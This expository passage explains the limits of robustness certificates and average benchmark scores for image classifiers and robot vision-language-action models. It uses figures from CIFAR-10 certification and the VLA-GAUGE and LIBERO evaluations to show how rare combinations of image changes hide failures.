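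A certificate applies only to one image, one range of transformations and one model of how pictures change. That model includes how the empty corners are filled. For yaws of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with black filling and 42 per cent with a mirror image. Their method also assumes a flat scene in which nothing blocks the view.

### What an average score leaves out

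A network that fails on every frame with three extreme values, and on no others, is 99.9999 per cent accurate under the independence assumption. If a shared cause makes such frames a hundred times as common, the network is still 99.99 per cent accurate. Differences this small are within the noise of an ordinary benchmark, which usually has too few images to include the combination.

Even large failures can go unnoticed in a familiar test. SimpleVLA-RL, one of the 12 robot models in *VLA-GAUGE*, had a reported success rate of 99.1 per cent on LIBERO, but completed only 8.0 per cent of the new tasks, before any change to the images. Averaging over several combinations can also hide failures. X-VLA kept an average of 18.9 per cent of its success under three combinations of changes, but the individual figures were 52.4, 3.5 and 0.9 per cent.

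Reporting accuracy separately for each combination would expose differences between them, if each has enough images. A model that classifies nine out of ten images correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between about 60 and 98 per cent. A benchmark with the same number of images for every combination gives rare combinations far more weight than they have in use, so its average is not a good estimate of everyday accuracy.
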